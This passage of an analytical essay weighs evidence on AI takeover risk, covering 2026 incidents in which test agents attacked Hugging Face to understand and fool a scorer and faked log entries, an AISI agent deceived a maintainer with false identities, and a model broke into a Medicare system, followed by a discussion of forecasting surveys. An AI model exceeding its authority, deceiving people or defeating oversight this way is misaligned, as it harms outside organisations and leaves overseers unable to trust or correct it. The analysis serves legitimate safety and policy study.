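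It would help to record how long people take to contain each incident and whether the next generation of systems fails in the same way. If containment gets faster and old failures stop recurring, the superforecasters' estimate of 5% becomes more believable. Carlsmith's 40% becomes more believable if the damage grows and companies keep releasing systems with known faults because their rivals do.

Evidence of this sort won't settle the sixth premise, which is partly a moral question. Hanson accepts that machines may gradually grow richer than people and come to run civilisation, and he is less troubled by this than many critics if the machines earn their position under fair rules. Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters here because he thought the premise was largely about ethics. Replacing his 95% with their 40% cuts the final estimate by more than half, so two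 people who agree on every fact about the machines could still differ by that much.

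## Using recorded incidents as evidence

The dispute over a machine takeover left open whether AI agents seek more power than their tasks require and whether people stop them in time. Evidence could help answer both questions. In several incidents in 2026, agents acted without permission on other people's computers, and companies, governments or independent researchers then investigated. An incident's value as evidence depends on where it happened and which concern someone uses it to support.

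### An order of evidence

Evidence about harm from machines comes in five kinds, listed here from the most direct to the least.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in ordinary use | An air defence system in service shoots down a friendly aircraft | The harm happens and, if someone counts the uses, how often | Whether more capable systems will do worse |
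| Harm to outsiders during tests | Agents in a hacking test break into another company | Systems can do this against real defences, and some will under those conditions | How often it would happen with normal safeguards |
| Behaviour confined to tests | An agent cheats on a programming exercise | The tendency exists, and certain conditions bring it out | Whether it would appear, or succeed, elsewhere |
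| Extrapolation | The tasks that agents can complete keep getting longer | What may come if the trend continues | Whether it will continue, and whether it measures the right ability |
| Argument alone | Power helps with almost any goal | The scenario deserves a closer look | How likely it is |

The order does not reflect how bad a harm is. Less direct evidence can also be better in some respects. Researchers can repeat a laboratory test a hundred times, count the failures and change one condition to find the cause, which they cannot do with a fatal crash.

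One event can also belong in different rows for different concerns. When agents break into a company during a test, the break-in is direct evidence of agents exceeding their authority. It supports concern about a takeover only by extrapolation, because someone still has to argue from what these agents did to what more capable ones would do.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to test how well its models could attack software. To pass an exercise, an agent had to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, by exploiting a specified security flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

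The agents got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models write out before they act.

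Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board and took no part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main surge, more than 90% joined in. The investigators describe one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

The trouble began with exercises that agents could not solve as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that came up on the board.

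The August investigation found that most of the attackers were looking for information about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. The first reports had given the motive as stealing answers. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. Some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that such a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

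The evidence for that motive is good but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels closely and thought the two aims often overlapped. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve any agent's score.

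The damage to Hugging Face was real but limited. OpenAI's technical report describes agents running commands on dozens of the company's production machines, copying four private code repositories and reaching some internal data. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of this sort, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

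This is about the strongest evidence a test can provide that agents exceed their authority. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. Agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and then carried on, one of them reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives a milder reading. It compares such agents to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want, and attributes their behavior to a gap between what people say and what they mean. That explanation fits an agent that cancels your phone plan when you ask it to save money on it, but it fits the July attack poorly, because the instructions ruled out what the agents did and the agents' own reasoning shows that they had registered the rule.

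### Alarmed and unalarmed readings

Cotra, one of the three investigators, is also among the most alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier and wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her sense of how far agents have already come toward a takeover, not the probability that one will happen.

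Cotra's reasons are the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked entry, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. Such an operation could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until the agents controlled the development of their own successors.

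OpenAI's account gives her some support. It describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began collecting access, credentials and other things that might be useful to the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* points to agents that left programs running after their own runs had ended, so that other agents would receive information about the grading.

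Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She also argues that talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its models are. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to descriptions of the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. She argues that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and draw attention away from the people who failed. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* makes a similar complaint about the headlines.

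Khlaaf is largely right about how the agents got out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an internal system as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt that system on 6 July, and two days later agents had made another.

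Poor containment doesn't explain why the agents attacked an uninvolved company once they were out. Whether they were sentient doesn't matter, because machine agency doesn't require sentience. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls the break-in a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but maintains that its implications are real.

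Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" can't be checked, because nobody knows how far a takeover is from present behaviour. Her scenario also requires agents to hide from people for months. The July agents often tried to evade automated security checks, but they wrote very little about avoiding detection by humans, and she grants that they weren't trying hard to be sneaky. The investigators found only between three and six agents that considered reporting other agents to a person, and none did.

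Both sides can use the finding about the scorer. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to seek control of a country, which supports those who are less worried about subjugation. But a scorer is also one way people check what machines do, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this one. The finding therefore supports the claim that agents will undermine oversight when it prevents them from finishing a task, but offers little support for the claim that they would seek power afterwards. Since no person graded the exercises, it also can't show whether the agents would have tried to fool a human grader.

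The investigation's terms excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for assessing a takeover argument. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that the model misled them.

### Other incidents of 2026

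The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

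In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI counted every run, so one can calculate rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would recur, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent and the runs were not independent. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

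AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the exercise. Impossible tasks only partly explain why they behaved this way. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that they could not finish within the rules, but in others an agent did the same thing even though it had everything it needed.

This incident is weaker evidence about authority than the July attack, but in one respect stronger evidence about takeover. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against people or deceiving them, so the comparison with a genie fits better here. But this time an agent deceived humans. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A machine trying to keep power would need the same skills. AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated all this as a fictional exercise, which could change what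 the behaviour means.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the next day that a malicious software package created by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The intrusions show directly that tests can harm outsiders. Whether they also show agents exceeding their authority depends on what the models had been told, because a model that breaks into a system described to it as part of the test is acting within its apparent authority. The intrusions add little support to fears of a takeover unless investigators find that the models did something their tasks could not explain.

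During training in June, an experimental OpenAI model had the much more ordinary task of finding out how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained access to a non-public part of the statistics service of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, ran commands there and downloaded internal files, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* (2026). OpenAI said that the model had not reached any patient records.

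Nobody asked the model in the Medicare case to hack anything, so the incident can't be explained as the result of a hacking test. That makes it the closest of these incidents to ordinary use, although the model was still in training and not intended for the public. It is good evidence that an agent may break into a system when it can't find a number it needs for a routine request. It is very weak evidence of a wish for control, since everything the model reportedly did was meant to answer a question about skin medicine.

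### How quickly people regained control

These incidents also provide some evidence on whether people can correct such failures, as Carlsmith's critics thought they probably could. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8 and Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, twelve days after it began. AISI's agents were active for about three days, but AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

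On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. In a November complaint against OpenAI, California alleged that the company's systems detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people stopped it.

The fall from twelve days to three days to two hours is only weak evidence of progress, because the incidents differ greatly in size and come from only two organisations. In the September case, the same sort of failure recurred after a repair. Together, the incidents are evidence that another of this kind will happen, and slight evidence that people will contain it. Cotra could add that the agents people caught made little effort to hide, so the times are weaker evidence about agents that would try to.

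### A car and a missile battery

Crashes and military accidents have more experienced investigators. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it lost the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

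The NTSB gave the probable cause as distraction, because the person in the driver's seat was looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Since the car was still in development, the death counts as harm to an outsider during a test, even though it happened on a public road. It is strong evidence that an autonomous vehicle can kill through misclassification, but it has no bearing on takeover because the car was not evading restrictions or acquiring resources.

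On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A British military board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The board blamed a combination of factors, including overly broad classification criteria, the crew's training, a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment and the battery's poor communications with its headquarters.

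A person approved that launch, so the case shows what happens when people have to rely on a machine's classification under time pressure. Applying it to a weapon that fires without approval requires a small extrapolation. Direct evidence about such weapons is scarce. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way.

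The NTSB can require companies to hand over evidence, whereas OpenAI set the terms for METR and Redwood Research's work and could redact non-public information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought AI companies should grant access like the NTSB's or be legally required to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has asked for more, including an investigation of whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

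### Harms that leave no record

A crash has a time, a place and a victim, and a break-in leaves logs, so people record both as incidents and can usually say which machine was involved. But a wrong refusal of benefits looks the same on paper as a correct one. From 2016, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often by crudely averaging their income. Many complained for years, but a royal commission did not report on the scheme until 2023. An incident count made in 2017 would have missed most of that harm.

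A gradual loss of human control would be even harder to find in the records, because nobody files a report when a ministry stops employing people who could do the work without its software.

Records also depend on what companies disclose. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The allegations are unproven, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, the public record held about a third of the cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that Australia's government also learned about the Medicare intrusion late. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the inquiry that its initial responses "fell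 short".

The absence of incidents is informative only if a real problem would have produced some. Let *p* be the chance that incidents would have been recorded by now if a concern were well founded, and suppose that none would be recorded if it were unfounded. Finding no incidents then multiplies the odds that the concern is well founded by 1 − *p*. For fatal crashes by driverless cars, *p* might be 0.9, so finding none would reduce the odds to a tenth of what they were. For a gradual loss of control, *p* might be 0.05, so finding none would reduce the odds by only 5%. Both values are invented, but a gap like this is why a ranking based on incident counts puts gradual harms too low.

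### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to act on a risk before there are good records of it, because AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and make some protective measures impossible.

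Governments already have proof that agents can exceed their authority, and most of the harm so far has been repairable. The dilemma is harder for a sudden seizure of control, because the only fully direct evidence would be the event itself.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that regulators who demand strong evidence before any regulation will tend to act on the risks that are easy to prove and neglect the others. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Researchers find it easier to study harms that they can measure and that have happened before, and they are more likely to notice harms to people like themselves. The paper adds that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation.

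They want the first rules to produce evidence, and propose 15 regulatory goals that would help, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. They don't conclude that governments should act on any fear.

The history of tobacco supports their argument less well than it appears to. When the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, the evidence was already strong and the industry was disputing it. That history is a reason to distrust interested parties who deny good evidence, but not a reason to act without good evidence.

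The counter-argument is that a low standard of proof has biases too. It favours whoever can describe the worst scenario, and it can lead to hard-to-repeal rules aimed at the wrong problem. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 model for about nine months, partly because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, and then released it after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. If the delay was a mistake, it did very little harm. A ban on a useful medical system would harm patients' health, and those patients would be as hard to count as the victims of a bad algorithm.

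Rules that only require information avoid much of this disagreement. A duty to report incidents is useful whether or not the reports are alarming, and it is far less burdensome than a ban. Even people who want policy to follow the science can accept it. In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should draw on evidence and help to generate it.

Incident reports would miss a gradual loss of control. To detect one, a government would have to collect other data, such as how often its officials overrule their software and whether a department can still do its work for a week with the software switched off.

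## Estimating the probability of events without precedent

A probability can come from counting past cases, from a model of how the event would happen, or from somebody's judgement. Counting works for online fraud. The FBI reported $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a forecaster can start from that trend and estimate how AI will change it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

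Counts become less useful when the machines change. AISI's count of unsanctioned actions, for example, describes seven particular models, and companies replace their models within months.

Models can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event when people understand the mechanism behind it. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth in 2050, even if nothing of that size has hit us in recorded history, because orbits follow known laws. No such law covers how a government reacts to a program that won't switch off. Carlsmith's model of a machine takeover organises his judgement into six premises and multiplies their probabilities, but he still had to judge each probability himself.

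Judgement is therefore the only source for estimating the probability of human subjugation. Estimates of near-term harms draw on all three sources, though unevenly. There are crash statistics for driverless cars but no useful count of power grids that failed because of an AI error. A ranking that includes both counted and guessed figures should label each one.

### What the surveys asked, and whom

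In September 2026, the research project AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey it has run since 2016. The respondents answered in December 2024, so their views predate the agents behind the incidents of 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied.

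AI Impacts' main question about harm, which gave no date, was how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of it. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across this question and two variants, about half the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

People worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question, and publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on how institutions fail. Researchers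 at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to a Harvard audience. Before the event, their median fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' figure for 2023. The wording and the date had also changed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a random sample. Interviews with company insiders have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%. The organisation that interviewed him had found its speakers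 through its own contacts and said they weren't representative.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave one answer for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

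The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. They had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The extinction medians in this table come from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

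| Event | Who answered | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2024 | No date | 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Domain experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2100 | 2% |
| AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2100 | 10% |
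| One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% |
| One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 2050 | 70% |

None of these questions is about subjugation alone. AI Impacts' question combines it with extinction, and AI Impacts admits it doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between the two. The questions that count deaths leave out a world in which machines rule and everybody stays alive. Someone who trusts the researchers can infer that their figure for subjugation is no higher than their combined figure, but not how much lower it is.

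The near-term figures are also less reliable than they look. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives roughly 15%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more pessimistic estimates from 272 experts surveyed in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as $100 billion in losses, by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%.

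They aren't independent, and the two studies measured different things. LEAP required a single event, while the list of 24 includes inequality and environmental harm, which can build up over years without any event. But a gap between 15% and possibly as high as 85%, over about five years, is reason to doubt that estimates of near-term harms are reliable.

### When general AI arrives is a separate question

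Newspapers often print a date for human-level AI next to a probability of disaster, as though one implied the other. Etzioni similarly used a survey about dates to dismiss Bostrom's fears. LEAP's respondents thought a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, but even under rapid progress they considered it less likely than not.

Forecast arrival dates are also unstable. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

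LEAP uses another definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as artificial general intelligence if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast is 2050.

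The answer to that question depends on the panel as well as on AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, points out that an earlier LEAP report confused the two. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would *say* that progress had been rapid. Suppose someone puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if that is true and a 20% chance if it isn't. That person's probability of the panel choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. The share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" is a third quantity. The institute corrected its text but defended the format, arguing that it can score a forecast about its panel in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really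 "rapid".

### How the forecasters have done

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172, and both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

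These four misses probably aren't separate failures, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. The same people expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so the misses don't reflect a general reluctance to expect progress.

Forecasters may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3 to 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

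Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters of either type did no better than a rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to ask several people.

The institute divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and found no significant relation between accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. This result matters most for ranking, because it means that backing whoever forecast better can't settle the dispute. Superforecasters' larger errors about AI don't show that their low estimates for extinction should rise. When they judged Carlsmith's premises, their optimism came from confidence that people would stop the damage, which a maths competition doesn't test.

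Short-range questions may never test estimates of unprecedented events well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### What divides optimists from pessimists

If better forecasters disagree about the risk, it helps to know exactly what they disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied this question in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several language models to break each guest's statements on AI risk into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. They then compared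 optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for premises that clashed.

Koçak and colleagues' analysis of existential risk produced 9,182 pairs of arguments, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They separated root disagreements from disagreements that would disappear if a root one were resolved. About 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts, though facts made up 39% of the premises, and only 11% were about values.

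The disagreement between Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, is typical. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, with good AI systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance after the first fatal mistake.

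Differing forecasts also divide people on near-term concerns. They accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs. Optimists expected new work to replace the old, as it has before, while pessimists thought AI breaks that pattern. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger role only in disagreements about AI companions, and that sample was too small to be sure.

The method is limited because podcast guests choose what to say in public and because language models sorted their arguments. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but they were checking what the guests had argued, not whether the models had correctly identified where two arguments clashed. A smaller study without either limitation reached a similar conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes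 its 22 participants, who formed a worried group that gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptical group that gave it 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of discussion brought little agreement, and that this study also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict.

The low figure for values may not apply to subjugation. Hardly anyone defends extinction, so there is little disagreement about whether it would be bad. A future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything is more open to dispute, and Hanson is fairly relaxed about it. Two forecasters could give that future the same probability and still disagree about whether to count it as a catastrophe.

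The finding about facts helps explain why the Hugging Face attack settled so little. Cotra and Khlaaf broadly agree on what the agents did, but they disagree about what caused it and what will follow.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. A count of similar past events could supply such a reason, and so could a theory, as physics does for purely physical systems. But they see no suitable class of events to count and no such theory of AI and society. That leaves judgement, which they consider a guess that looks more precise than it is. Bareis and colleagues made the same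 complaint about academic papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare events are reliable. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 38 unrelated disasters. Even if 1% is exactly right, there is a 68% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 0.01%, almost certainly none happens. The outcome would therefore usually be the same in both cases, even though one risk is a hundred times larger.

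Some people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe concede that they lack a reliable way to do so. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, discussed the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

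The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to guess. AI Impacts argues that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing how large its benefits and harms will be, and that many informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. The uncertainty that prevents anyone from showing that the risk is 10% also prevents them from showing that it is negligible.

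The reply is right, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose a government declines to spend $1 million on a measure against a possible loss of $1 billion. If it cares only about expected cost, it must think the measure would reduce the chance of the loss by less than 0.1 percentage points. This gives an upper limit rather than an exact estimate, though the limit may be enough to make the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and checking whether a policy does so requires writing the range down.

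Their argument is strongest against using a single figure, such as the researchers' 10%, to justify a costly or coercive law. It is weaker against using estimates to decide what to investigate, because a foundation awarding a research grant coerces no one and can change its decision the next year.

### When the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment. A variant of the question limited the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The probability for the variant can't be higher, because any disaster it covers is also caused by AI advances. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the variant. Different researchers answered the two questions, but AI Impacts had assigned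 them at random. Mentioning a loss of control probably made a disaster easier to imagine. Someone ranking human subjugation could quote either figure, even though one is double the other.

The format of the answer can have a far bigger effect. In an experiment connected with the tournament, some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

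AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers are more reliable. It adds that a person who means one in a million would type 0 or 1 rather than 5, which is plausible for its own respondents. But until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, percentage estimates from people who rarely think about tiny risks deserve little weight as a measure of *how* small the risk is.

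### A procedure for making an estimate

The following steps won't make a guess reliable, but they let other people see what kind of guess it is.

1. *Define the event and the date.* Say who would decide whether it had happened, and keep the arrival of a technology separate from the harm it might do. The earlier forecast, in which an AI system seizes a large country's power supply before 2050 and keeps it for at least a year, will serve as an example.
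2. *Get several ranges from people who haven't yet heard each other's answers.* Include people who disagree about the causes, such as a grid engineer and a researcher who studies misbehaving agents. Ask each for a low, a central and a high figure, since Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts was uncertainty within individual experts and the other half disagreement between them. Ask some of them in percentages and some as "1 in X".
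3. *Report the spread along with any average.* The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) does this well. For the chance of a third world war, it printed its members' four estimates (10%, 10%, 40% and 12%), then the range, then an average of 15%.
4. *Name what would change the estimate.* Ask each person for an observation that would at least double their figure and one that would at least halve it. On the power supply, one person might name an experiment in which agents keep engineers locked out for a week, and another a national drill in which operators run the grid by hand.

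The choice of average in step 3 can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose five people's central estimates for the power-supply forecast are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The median is 0.5%, but the mean is about 2.5%, mostly because of the 10% estimate. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His model gave about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he preferred to stress that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

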